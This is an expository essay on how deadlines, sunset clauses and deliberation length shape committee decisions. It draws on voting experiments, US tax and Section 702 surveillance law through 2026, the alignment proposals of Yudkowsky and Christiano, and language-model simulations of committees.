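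Groups that had to decide unanimously did best once the researchers took the cost of waiting into account. They were more accurate only because they had to wait for their most demanding member. Their members were no more careful than people deciding alone.

Real majority-rule groups decided sooner and on weaker evidence than groups the researchers constructed by combining the choices of people who had decided alone. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that people like to have a say, and that under majority rule the slowest of the three members may never get one. Hurrying may also be rational for members who expect their colleagues to lower their standards, because waiting is worth less when others are likely to make a poor decision later.

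None of these groups had a deadline, but the majority groups stopped after an average of 23 seconds, when the optimum was 39. Removing the records board's deadline might add little deliberation if four tired members can end the discussion. If the board did deliberate longer, members who had already waited a long time might accept arguments they would have rejected on Monday.

Giving the board exactly one more week resembles choosing the waiting time in advance in the experiment, while letting it continue until it is confident resembles being free to stop at any time. Participants got higher payoffs overall when they could stop at any time, but majority groups decided slightly more accurately with a time chosen in advance, because it kept them from rushing. The participants shared a single goal and never spoke to each other, so these results apply best to boards whose members disagree about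 facts but want the same thing.

### When learning prevents agreement

If members want different things, they can learn from new facts who will lose. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, studies a committee of two factions that must both agree before a project can go ahead. His main example is a railway between two regions. They share the cost, but only one will get the factory that the railway attracts. The firm building the factory will announce its choice at some unknown time, and the losing region will then block the railway for good.

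Suppose the railway costs each region $3 million and the factory is worth $10 million. At first there is a 60% chance that the factory will go to region A. For simplicity, suppose also that only an announcement in A's favour could come early, and that neither region minds waiting. Each month without news makes B more hopeful. B would gain from approving the railway today, but it would rather wait until A is about to withdraw its support, which happens when A's chance falls to 30%. The probability that no announcement comes before then is 57%.

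| | Both regions must decide today | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that they build the railway | 100% | 57% |
| Region A's expected gain | $3 million | $0 |
| Region B's expected gain | $1 million | $2.3 million |
| Total | $4 million | $2.3 million |

The railway is worth $4 million more than it costs wherever the factory goes. Waiting only gives B a better chance of winning, at the risk of losing the project altogether. A deadline raises the total gain and moves some of it from B to A.

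If there is no deadline, raising the cost to $4 million for each region increases the railway's chance of approval from 57% to 67%. A would now withdraw once its chance fell to 40%, so B has to agree sooner.

Ginzburg shows that a deadline raises total welfare under fairly broad conditions within this model. The two factions must have opposed interests, and each must have a veto. News must be public and tend to come sooner if it favours one particular faction (A in the example). The project must be rejected if the committee misses the deadline. The committee must also be prone to delay without a deadline, since a deadline has no effect if both factions would approve the project immediately. The exception is when the project has a high cost and A has only a small share of the members, because the total loss to B's members can then outweigh the total gain to A's.

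Other models reach different conclusions. When everyone would choose the same option if they knew all the facts, as jurors might, free information can't prevent agreement. Ginzburg also cites a model by Bruno Strulovici in which voters learn their own preferences by trying out a risky policy but stop learning too soon.

The records board usually decides by majority, so neither side has a veto. But suppose its rules required five votes, and the members had agreed on a procedure for relatives without knowing which department would have to run it. An assistant that imagined another month of inquiries might reveal the department and give its allies a reason to block the rule. The man asking for his sister's file would then have no answer, even though the members knew more.

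### More thought or more evidence

Committee members can use extra time to think harder about what they already know or to discover something new. The two are easy to confuse because both can change people's minds. Lizzeri and Yariv cite a survey of 1,385 jurors from 172 trials in Arizona, in which over 40% said they had changed their minds during the final deliberations, after the evidence had closed. They compare such a jury to a study group going through its lecture notes, because it has to sort a lot of conflicting material and decide how much each piece matters.

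An assistant can do a fair amount of this work itself. If the board had a folder of past complaints on Friday and never opened it, the assistant can read it and consider what it would have meant to each member. It should be more careful about predicting how a divided board would respond. In another set of trials that Lizzeri and Yariv describe, juries with a strong majority for guilt at the first vote convicted in 77 of 89 cases, and those with a strong majority for innocence acquitted in 67 of 71, but closely divided juries were much less predictable.

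The assistant doesn't know what new evidence an inquiry that never happened would have found. Suppose the members were 60% confident that releasing files is safe, and that an inquiry was equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 30%. The average of the two is still 60%. The average after any inquiry should match the members' current confidence, because if they expected the findings to raise or lower it on average, they should already have adjusted it. If the board required 80% confidence to release the files, the assistant should report an even chance of release, because it would have to make up the findings to report a definite yes.

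The assistant may have a log of last year's requests that the members could have checked in ten minutes, so even a short extension can reasonably include it. A survey of everyone whose records the board holds would take months, so it belongs only in an extension of several months. If someone misused a file on Tuesday, that could not have influenced the members the previous Friday. The assistant should leave that event out if it keeps the time rule, but if it renews the session, the members meet again after Tuesday and would know about it.

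Wald's thresholds depend on how much is lost by gathering more evidence, and they move towards certainty as that loss shrinks. If removing the time rule means members can inquire forever and lose nothing, they have no reason to stop at 81% or even 99%. The assistant has to assume that waiting does some harm, and in this case it could start with the harm that delay does to the man and his sister. If she is unconscious in hospital and her doctors need her history, the imagined board may have an hour. If he is researching the family tree, it can probably wait for the survey.

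## Sunset clauses in American tax and surveillance law

Most of the deadlines and time limits covered so far end a discussion or force a decision. A sunset clause limits how long the decision lasts, and members can bargain over the expiry date like any other part of the text. Someone who would vote against a permanent law may accept the same law for two years, so an assistant that leaves out the sunset clause may imagine a law that would never have passed.

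### Tax cuts with an end date

In 2001 President George W. Bush and Republican leaders wanted large tax cuts but couldn't count on 60 votes in the Senate, so they used budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, lets any senator object to a reconciliation provision that would increase the deficit beyond the years the budget covers, usually ten. Overriding the objection takes 60 votes. Permanent tax cuts would have lost revenue indefinitely, so the Economic Growth and Tax Relief Reconciliation Act ended its cuts on 31 December 2010. The final version passed the Senate by 58 votes to 33.

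Few supporters of the 2001 tax cuts wanted them to end. They accepted an expiry date because they lacked the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid one, and another month of debate would not necessarily have changed that. But an assistant that imagined the Senate without the 60-vote requirement should probably expect the cuts to have no sunset clause.

The act gradually reduced the estate tax and abolished it for people who died in 2010, but the clause brought it back in 2011 with a top rate of 55%, a result that hardly anyone would have chosen.

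As the deadline approached, President Obama wanted to keep the income tax cuts for most households but end them for couples making more than $250,000. Republicans wanted to keep them all. In December 2010 Congress extended the cuts for everyone for two years. In exchange, Obama got 13 more months of federal unemployment benefits and a one-year cut in payroll taxes.

Congress missed the next deadline, at the end of 2012, by almost a day. The Senate passed the American Taxpayer Relief Act at about two in the morning on 1 January 2013, and the House passed it late that evening. The act made the lower rates permanent for individuals with taxable incomes up to $400,000 and couples up to $450,000. Above those levels, the top rate rose from 35% to 39.6%.

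The sunset clause probably made this deal possible. If the 2001 cuts had been permanent, Democrats would have needed a Republican House to vote for higher taxes on the rich. Because the cuts were due to expire, taxes would rise for nearly everyone who paid income tax if Congress did nothing, and House Republicans were deciding how much of that increase to cancel.

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 also went through reconciliation. It permanently cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, but most of its provisions for individuals were due to lapse at the end of 2025, including lower rates, a larger standard deduction and a bigger child tax credit. One argument for making the corporate cut permanent is that companies plan investments many years ahead. A more cynical explanation is that the individual cuts needed less protection, because a later Congress would hesitate to raise taxes on millions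 of households.

In July 2025, Republicans made most of the individual provisions permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. By the usual accounting method, this would have increased later deficits and run into the Byrd rule again. Senate Republicans instead measured the cost against a baseline that assumed the current tax cuts would continue, even though existing law had them expiring. If a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and expires in December, extending it costs $100 billion a year by the usual method and nothing by theirs. Anyone who had predicted the 2025 debate by assuming the Senate's budget rules would stay fixed would have missed this change in how senators applied them.

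### What each renewal of Section 702 bought

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Agencies also collected the messages of Americans in contact with those targets. The FBI could then search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant, which critics in both parties have long wanted to change.

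Every renewal of Section 702 since 2008 has set a new expiry date, and renewals have generally been Congress's opportunity to amend the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). A 2007 forerunner was set to expire after only 180 days.

| Enacted | New expiry date | What the two sides traded |
|---|---|---|
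| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Agencies got a replacement for the expired 2007 law, subject to yearly court approval |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | No changes beyond the date |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Agencies got six years; critics got rules for searches and limits on the FBI |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | Four more months to negotiate |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Critics got a shorter term and tighter rules for FBI searches; agencies avoided a warrant requirement and gained some new powers |
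| April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Ten more days |
| April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | About six more weeks |

The four-month extension in 2023 was part of the annual defence bill, which the House passed by 310 votes to 118, according to The Record's *Debate over US surveillance powers pushed into 2024*.

In April 2024, House Republicans bargained over the length of Section 702's renewal. Their leaders proposed five years. Donald Trump, then running for president, urged his allies to kill the law, and 19 Republicans blocked the bill. Speaker Mike Johnson cut the term to two years, and all 19 then voted to bring the bill to the floor, the journalist Charlie Savage reported. The shorter term may not have been the only reason, because Johnson also made it easier to pass a separate bill on government purchases of personal data, but Lawfare's *House Passes Section 702 Reauthorization* describes the two-year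 term as a key concession.

An amendment to require warrants failed on a tie, 212 to 212, and the House passed the bill by 273 votes to 147. The bill required the FBI to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer for most searches for Americans' data. It also broadened the definition of the companies that agencies could compel to help, and let agencies use the programme against more drug traffickers and to vet foreign travellers.

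Critics had several reasons to want the shorter term. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, said it gave Congress two years to see whether the changes worked, according to CBS News' *House approves bill renewing FISA spy program after GOP upheaval threatened passage*. Lawmakers also saw the shorter term as a way to make the FBI follow the new rules, The Record reported. If Trump won the election, he would be president when the law next came up for renewal, and this would give Republicans another chance to revise it, according to Axios' *House passes modified spy bill after days of uncertainty* (2024).

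Trump won but didn't do what those Republicans had hoped. In April 2026 his administration pressed them to accept an 18-month renewal with no reforms, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. An assistant reconstructing the 2024 bargain therefore has to use what members expected at the time. If it gives them knowledge of 2026, some of them lose a reason to accept the deal.

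### The authority comes due in 2026

Early on 17 April 2026, three days before the deadline, a dozen Republicans blocked a five-year renewal with modest changes, and 20 blocked an 18-month renewal. Congress moved the expiry date to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal with limited reforms, but Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate wouldn't accept the ban. The Senate sent back a short extension, which the House passed 261 to 111, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

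In the weeks before the June deadline, members seemed to be moving towards a three-year deal with moderate reforms. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was his choice, Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, 218 to 198. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, and at least one cited privacy, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump for trying to tie the renewal to a voting bill he couldn't pass.

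Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but collection continued. A court order already in force lasts until it expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and in March the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection. The Brennan Center, which favours a warrant requirement, says that a similar provision has survived a challenge. In that case, Yahoo refused to comply with a directive after the 2007 law lapsed, and the court ordered it to comply.

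This made the June deadline much less of a threat. Members who let it pass risked new legal challenges from companies, but they didn't immediately shut down the programme. In November Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The more important date is probably 17 March 2027, when the court's approval will end, by the Brennan Center's calculation. After that, without a new law, agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target.

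As of 18 November 2026, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal of Section 702 in this year's defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) writes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a defender of the programme, urged Republicans to renew it before January because next year's version would be "very different".

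### Why an expiry date can win a vote

A two-year example shows how a sunset clause can make agreement possible. Suppose parties A and B are considering a law that is worth 1 to each of them this year. Next year it will still be worth 1 to A, but it is equally likely to be worth 1 or −4 to B, who won't know which until then. Having no law is worth 0 to both.

If the law is permanent and repeal needs A's consent, B can't get rid of it, because A gains by keeping it. B's expected total is

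1 + ½(1) + ½(−4) = −0.5,

so B refuses. If the law expires after a year and both parties must agree to renew it, B renews only if it is worth 1. B then expects

1 + ½(1) + ½(0) = 1.5,

and accepts.

| | A expects | B expects | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | 2 | −0.5 | No |
| One-year law, renewable by consent | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

A would prefer the permanent law but can't get it. If an assistant removes the sunset clause to imagine the same agreement lasting longer, A and B no longer have an agreement, even though both wanted the law this year.

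The result depends on the probability *p* of the bad outcome. B expects 2 − 5*p* from a permanent law and accepts it when *p* is at most 40%. B might also accept a permanent law at even odds if it could pay A to agree to repeal. In the bad case, B gains 4 from repeal and A loses only 1, so both could benefit from a deal. B would accept the permanent law if it expected to pay at most 3, but A might demand nearly 4.

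A sunset clause protects B only if A can't renew the law alone. In 2025 Republicans made the individual tax cuts permanent without any Democratic votes. If *q* is the chance that A will have the votes to renew the law alone next year, B expects 1.5 − 2*q* from the temporary law, because B suffers the loss of 4 whenever A has those votes and the law turns out badly. B should refuse the temporary law if *q* is above 75%.

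### Inheriting last year's decision

In the example, the parties agree on this year's policy but disagree about making it next year's default. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study this problem in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. In their model, circumstances change the parties' preferences over time, and the last policy they agreed on stays in force until they agree on another. Each party therefore votes partly on how hard a policy will be to undo. This makes the parties behave as if they disagreed more than they do, and makes policy respond less to events. In some cases, the parties never change the policy.

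In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) make a case for lasting defaults. In their model, two parties divide a budget each year between a public good and payments to their own supporters. Mandatory spending on the public good continues at last year's level unless both parties agree to change it. Discretionary spending must be approved again each year, much as if it had a one-year sunset clause. Mandatory programmes lead to more spending on the public good. Before they know who will hold power, both parties expect to do better under mandatory programmes if they are patient, not too polarised, and likely to alternate in power.

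The parties in the two models fear different things. B worries that a policy will turn out badly and that A will refuse to undo it, so an expiry date helps. A party that expects to lose power may worry more that its successor will underfund a programme they both value, and a default that the successor can't change on its own offers some protection. An assistant that adds or removes an expiry date therefore needs to know what the members were afraid of.

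A sunset clause also differs from the renewed-session treatment in the default that the next meeting inherits. When an assistant renews a session, the members start from the last result, so the law would still be in force next year and A could keep it there. Under a sunset clause, next year's meeting starts with no law. If B knows in advance that the parties will meet again, it should accept the law this year only if the law has a sunset clause.

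### The price of deciding again

Expiry dates give interest groups a reason to lobby again. Kysar (2006) argues in *The Sun Also Rises* that temporary tax provisions help legislators extract repeated support from the groups that benefit. Privacy groups have had to keep campaigning too. More than two dozen organisations signed a letter in November 2026 asking Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Renewals also get tied to unrelated issues, such as the digital-currency ban and the dispute over Pulte.

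Suppose that in the two-year example each party spends *c* on next year's fight over renewal, whatever the result. When the chance of a bad outcome is 50%, each expects 1.5 − *c* from the temporary law, which is still better than no law if *c* is below 1.5. The comparison is closer when a permanent law could also pass. If the chance of a bad outcome is only 20%, the parties' combined gain is 3 from a permanent law and 3.6 − 2*c* from a temporary one, so the temporary law is better for the two together only if *c* is below 0.3.

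Those calculations assume that B learns next year whether the law has turned out badly. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) argues that the chance to learn before deciding again is an advantage of temporary laws. But Roy's two-year test of Section 702 produced evidence that is hard to interpret. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The 2024 act can't explain the whole fall, because it wrote into law some practices the FBI had already adopted. Lawfare notes that the Justice Department was reporting success with those practices in March 2024, before the act passed. The totals also don't show how many of the remaining searches a judge would have allowed. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit*, supporters and critics disagree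 about what the numbers show.

If the records board adopted a one-year rule to see how it worked, an assistant should ask what the members agreed to measure and what result would have changed their votes, rather than assume that the year would settle the argument.

### Imagined time and calendar time

An assistant that imagines a committee deliberating for an extra month doesn't have to treat expiry dates as a month nearer. If the month is only meant to let members consider more arguments, the assistant can suppose that they consider them all on the day of the real decision, with the same people in office and every expiry date as far away as before. It needs to move the calendar only if the extra time is meant to allow for something that takes real time, such as an inquiry or an election.

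If an assistant does move the calendar forward, it also has to update everything that depends on the date. Suppose it imagines Congress discussing Section 702 from 18 November 2026. The same members are still in office after one month, but a new Congress has replaced them after two. After four months, the court's approval has expired by the Brennan Center's calculation, and opponents of the programme can get much of what they want by doing nothing. It would therefore be a mistake to imagine November's members deliberating under March's deadline pressure.

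A late decision can either shorten a law or postpone its expiry, depending on how the sunset clause is worded. The 2001 tax cuts ended on a fixed date, so passing them a month later would have shortened them by a month. The 2024 surveillance act instead lasted two years from its enactment. The Senate passed it shortly after the old authority expired at midnight on 19 April, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, so the new authority ran until 20 April 2026.

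Suppose the records board's instructions lapse on 30 June, and the man asks for his sister's file on 10 June. The instructions are in force on the day he asks, so the assistant should normally keep the date at 10 June, even if it imagines the board discussing the request for three or four more weeks. If it also moved the date forward, it could find that the instructions had lapsed before the board reached an answer. The assistant's answer should also expire with the text it completes. If the board accepted that text for only one year, the assistant has no basis for treating a rule it inferred from the text as permanent.

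## Alignment proposals and simulated committees

A real committee has to stop eventually, because its members get tired, lose their seats or run out of time. An AI system that imagines people deliberating could give them centuries, so somebody has to decide when the imagined discussion ends. Two early proposals in AI *alignment*, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, handle this differently. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) looked for wishes that people would share after a great deal of reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defined an AI's goal through the answer that a simulated person would eventually give.

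Neither proposal keeps a real committee's procedures. Researchers can now use language models to simulate a committee, including its chair and voting rule, but the simulation must also end at some point. A limit on its length can act as an unintended deadline.

### Four ways to extend someone's thinking

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition* is to take box B, since he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted a very powerful AI to work out the volition of all humanity by extending people's thinking in four ways.

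First, they would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would also think faster or better. After another week of thought, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. They would be more like the people they wish they were, so a man who wants to kill out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow that hatred, would lose the wish to kill. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together", so the AI has to estimate how people would influence one another.

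Longer thought is therefore only part of the proposal. It would help the person with the ropes, but Fred could think about the two closed boxes for a year and still choose the wrong one.

In answering a question about how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky describes giving people new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what they would believe after fifty years of growing up. These examples illustrate an ideal that the AI would try to approximate, and he doesn't suggest that it should stop after exactly one year or fifty.

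He measures how far the extrapolation has gone by *distance*, roughly how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Distance can be very different from time. A board member might need ten seconds to accept that staff had pulled the wrong woman's file, but years to accept that adults have no right to keep their records from their families.

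### What happens to the voting rule

Yudkowsky wants the AI to estimate how people would argue with and learn from one another, because he thinks it would be a mistake to extrapolate someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell. He doesn't use any existing legislature's procedures, or even majority rule, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about.

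In the same essay, he then had second thoughts about building these rules into the starting design. If changing the rules required a political compromise, people might never be able to change a bad rule about compromise. He therefore wanted extrapolated humanity to be able to replace the whole procedure, including the method of extrapolation.

More time may not help a committee whose own rules block change, which is a good reason to look beyond its procedures. Suppose a records board needs five votes to change any rule, including the five-vote rule. Four members could spend a year finding excellent arguments for a lower threshold and still be unable to adopt it. If an AI assistant simulates a longer deliberation but keeps the board's procedures fixed, it keeps this obstacle too.

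But someone has to choose a starting procedure, and Yudkowsky accepts that this gives the programmers influence. Different starting points might lead to different end points, each of which looks best by its own standards. If the first definition failed, he would want the programmers to rethink their whole approach before trying another, and would allow about three tries in all. Someone who can keep trying definitions can stop at one whose result they like. Similarly, if an assistant tries extensions of one week, two weeks and then a month, and picks the length after seeing the results, it is choosing the answer, even if each length seems reasonable.

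Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the AI's proposed outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. The Last Judge couldn't amend the outcome, so the choice would resemble the vote on a school budget in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If the judge said no, the reversion outcome would be a world without the AI's plan. Unlike the budget official, the AI isn't supposed to exploit a bad reversion outcome to get something it wants.

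### Reaching a stable end point

One way to stop is to continue until further reflection changes nothing. Yudkowsky explains this with the idea of wisdom. A person can't simply ask which definition of wisdom they would choose if they were wiser, because they would need a definition to answer. But they can ask which definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster. That slightly wiser person can then choose a better definition, and so on. Write the first definition as W₀ and the later ones as W₁, W₂ and so on. The process has reached a steady state when

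Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ.

The process ends when someone reaches a steady state, after which more time adds nothing, rather than at a fixed deadline. They might reach it within a week, but if they haven't reached it after a century, the process is still unfinished.

But a person's deliberation may have several possible end points. Suppose a member of the records board rates her support for releasing files on a scale from 0 to 100. Each week she mostly notices arguments for the side she already favours, so the gap between her rating and 50 doubles until her rating reaches 0 or 100.

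| Starting rating | After one week | After two weeks | After three weeks | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 100 |
| 55 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

A member's rating is steady at 0, 50 and 100, though the slightest push would move it away from 50. A program also needs a threshold below which movement counts as none. If it stops when a rating moves by less than one point in a week, it will stop after the first week for a member who starts at 50.4 and report that she is undecided, even though seven weeks of deliberation would have taken her to 100.

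An end point can also be stable for reasons that have little to do with good reflection. Arbital raises this problem for the idea of asking an AI to predict what civilisation would think in a thousand years. By then, people might have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their brains. Their opinions might never change again, but this wouldn't show that they had considered all the arguments.

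For this reason, some people argue that simulating immortal people in an artificial world for a very long time would not carry out coherent extrapolated volition. The simulated people could bully each other or fall into a shared delusion. Rules against coercion would help, but people disagree about what counts as coercion, so writing those rules requires choosing between values. Running the simulation also raises a moral problem, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky discusses this worry, though he thinks the AI might be able to predict well enough without that much detail.

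Bargaining can also lead a committee to stop without agreeing. In the model of rounds, when there is no last vote, the records board keeps refusing relatives because two members who want release fear what would follow it. More reflection on the merits of release wouldn't necessarily change their votes.

### When there is no answer

Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree, as long as their more distant selves don't object. If that fails, it can try carrying out the steps in one other order. If that fails too, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in particular, rather than force an answer from a method it has found inadequate.

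His proposal therefore has something like a reversion outcome. According to Arbital, the AI should leave a matter alone when people's wishes about it don't cohere. It should stop another AI from turning people into paperclips, because almost everyone would want that, but it should stay out of the choice of pizza toppings, on which people may never agree.

That works well when leaving people alone is an acceptable choice. It is less helpful to the man who wants his sister's file, because doing nothing means refusing him. The assistant can still act on smaller points the members would agree on. For example, all seven would presumably want it to check that he is her brother, even though they would disagree about what to do next.

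Arbital also discusses someone whose preferences go in a circle, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helpful friend could offer all three at once and see which the person picks, or explain the problem and ask what the person would like the friend to do about it.

The records board's majorities go in the same kind of circle. If each member voted once for their favourite rule, refusal would win with three votes, and the other two rules would get two each. But this is a different procedure from the board's pairwise votes, and refusal would win only because the other four members split. It might be better to tell the board about the circle, since the members could then agree on how to break it. The assistant would still have to predict what they would agree on, and members who knew which procedure helped them would probably argue for it.

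Sometimes a compromise is easy to find. If two people want different kinds of juice and can bring only one carton, Arbital suggests finding a juice that one likes and the other doesn't mind, then flipping a coin to decide who gets the better deal. But the board members are deciding what happens to someone else's records, so a compromise between them may not be fair to her.

### Bargaining from a terrible default

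What happens if people don't agree can matter even when the imagined negotiation is very long. Arbital describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for a kind of parliament in which conflicting ethical theories bargain. In its original form, the theories start from a baseline where each has some chance of becoming dictator. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note crediting Thomas Cederborg with pointing out a serious flaw in this baseline.

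Suppose 99 people out of 100 would use the AI's resources to make a world worth 1 to everybody. The last person genuinely wants to make a hell worth −100 to the other 99. If they fail to agree, a random draw makes one of them dictator. Each of the 99 then expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other 99 people would do slightly better with nothing, which is worth 0. The last person can therefore demand all the resources in exchange for not hurting them, and they should accept.

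The negotiators would need a different baseline to solve this problem. More time wouldn't help, because they already understand their positions perfectly. The records board's default is much milder, but an assistant that imagines the members bargaining should be just as careful about what it tells them will happen if they fail to agree. The same seven people could reach different agreements depending on whether the default is last year's instructions, this year's text with its gap, or whatever the chair chooses.

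### One simulated person with centuries to think

Christiano's proposal develops what Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, in which programmers give an AI a way to find the right goal instead of writing the goal themselves. As the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises it, the programmers define a mathematical model of one person's brain, then specify an environment where the simulated person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever *utility function* (a rule for scoring outcomes) the simulated person comes up with.

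The simulation's result is defined even if nobody runs it. The post compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), a precise definition even though nobody can count them. The hope is that the AI could at least estimate what the person would have said.

In his abstract, Christiano claims only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. The best reason for his approach is its precision, because critics can point to the brain, the environment or the way the person gives an answer and explain what might go wrong. That is harder with phrases like "the people we wished we were".

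The deliberation ends when the simulated person settles on an answer. She can study for as long as she likes, build tools, and wait until she thinks her views have stopped changing. She has no colleagues to outvote her or wear her down, so the proposal avoids most of the bargaining problems a committee faces. But other people get no vote, so critics can reasonably ask why her conclusions should decide anything for them.

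An AI that takes its goal from a person's imagined deliberation gets no goal if she keeps finding interesting questions and never finishes. Suppose the programmers gave her 500 years and told the AI to treat all outcomes as equally good if she hadn't answered by then. That indifference would be the reversion outcome, the default that applies if she misses the deadline. In year 499 she might hand in a utility function she thought was badly flawed, because the alternative was an AI with no reason to help anyone.

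*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal replaces a question about right and wrong, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with "how long do we run the simulation?", about which they have no strong intuitions. The post allows that the person's views might stabilise, in which case the exact length would matter little. But this could depend on other choices, such as whether the environment occasionally puts the person under stress.

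Even details that seem unrelated to time can affect how the person thinks. In the post's example, hungry people may reason badly and be less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulation. But someone who could never be hungry might gradually lose sympathy for people who are. Three centuries without hunger could therefore affect the simulated philosopher differently from three hours, and she might not notice that she had lost this sympathy.

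The objection would be weaker if people with different starting views, in different environments, all reached the same answer. The post compares this to travellers who stop on different hills but can all see the same bright beacon. People might instead settle on the conclusion closest to their starting views, since a person can be satisfied with her conclusions and still have missed a better argument. We can't tell from experience which is more likely, because no one has ever spent centuries thinking.

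### Why an assistant might keep the committee

| | Who deliberates | What ends the deliberation | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone, including their influence on one another | Wishes agree and more distant selves don't object | The AI leaves the question alone or shuts down |
| Christiano's proposal | One simulated person | The person settles on an answer | The AI has no goal unless the definition supplies a default |
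| The board under its own procedures | Seven members | A vote or Friday's deadline | Last year's instructions stay in force |

The two alignment proposals address a much larger question than whether a man may see his sister's file. Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligence should do for all humanity, including future generations. If a small group's present rules governed that decision forever, any mistake in them might be impossible to correct. This risk is the strongest argument for letting reflection change the procedures as well as the outcome.

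The board has a narrower job, and it can change its instructions next week. If an assistant keeps the board's procedures when it imagines the deliberation, the members can recognise the answer as theirs and the people they serve can challenge it. An assistant that imagined the members with unlimited knowledge and fifty years of moral growth might find a better rule, but it could hardly claim that the board had authorised that rule.

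Yudkowsky's advice about ordinary helpers supports this caution. He thinks a person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at predicting each other and too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, since a wish it obeys could kill everyone. A records assistant, however, is much more like a human helper.

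This suggests a way to limit an imagined deliberation without choosing a number of days. The assistant can ask whether the members would readily accept the result if the assistant showed them the new arguments on Monday morning. A forgotten fact about the filing system would probably pass this test even if finding it took a week, but a new theory of family privacy probably wouldn't, even if a fast computer could derive it in a second. The test still needs a rule for disagreement, because four members might accept the result at once while three never would.

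### Committees made of language models

A *language model* is an AI system that generates text by continuing the text it is given. To simulate a committee, a researcher can give the model a description of one member and the discussion so far, and have it write what that member might say. The researcher adds the reply to the transcript, moves on to the next member, and holds a vote after some number of rounds. *FOMC In Silico*, for example, simulates the committee that sets US interest rates.

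A researcher simulating a committee can include its real speaking order and voting rule, which neither alignment proposal does. But each speech takes time and money to generate, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Researchers therefore set limits that the real committee may not have.

| Limit in the program | Possible effect on the simulated committee |
|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Creates a deadline, whether or not the members know about it |
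| Length of each speech | Helps members whose position is quick to explain |
| Length of the whole transcript | Lets long speeches use up other members' time |
| Amount of earlier discussion that stays visible | Makes members forget early arguments and concessions |
| Stopping when the votes stop changing | Can mistake a pause for a settled view |

Suppose a researcher simulates the records board with a limit of 12,000 words. If each of the seven members speaks for 200 words at a time, a round takes 1,400 words, so the board gets eight full rounds. The remaining 800 words are enough for only the first four members to speak again. If each member speaks for 400 words at a time, the board gets four full rounds, and only two members get an extra turn.

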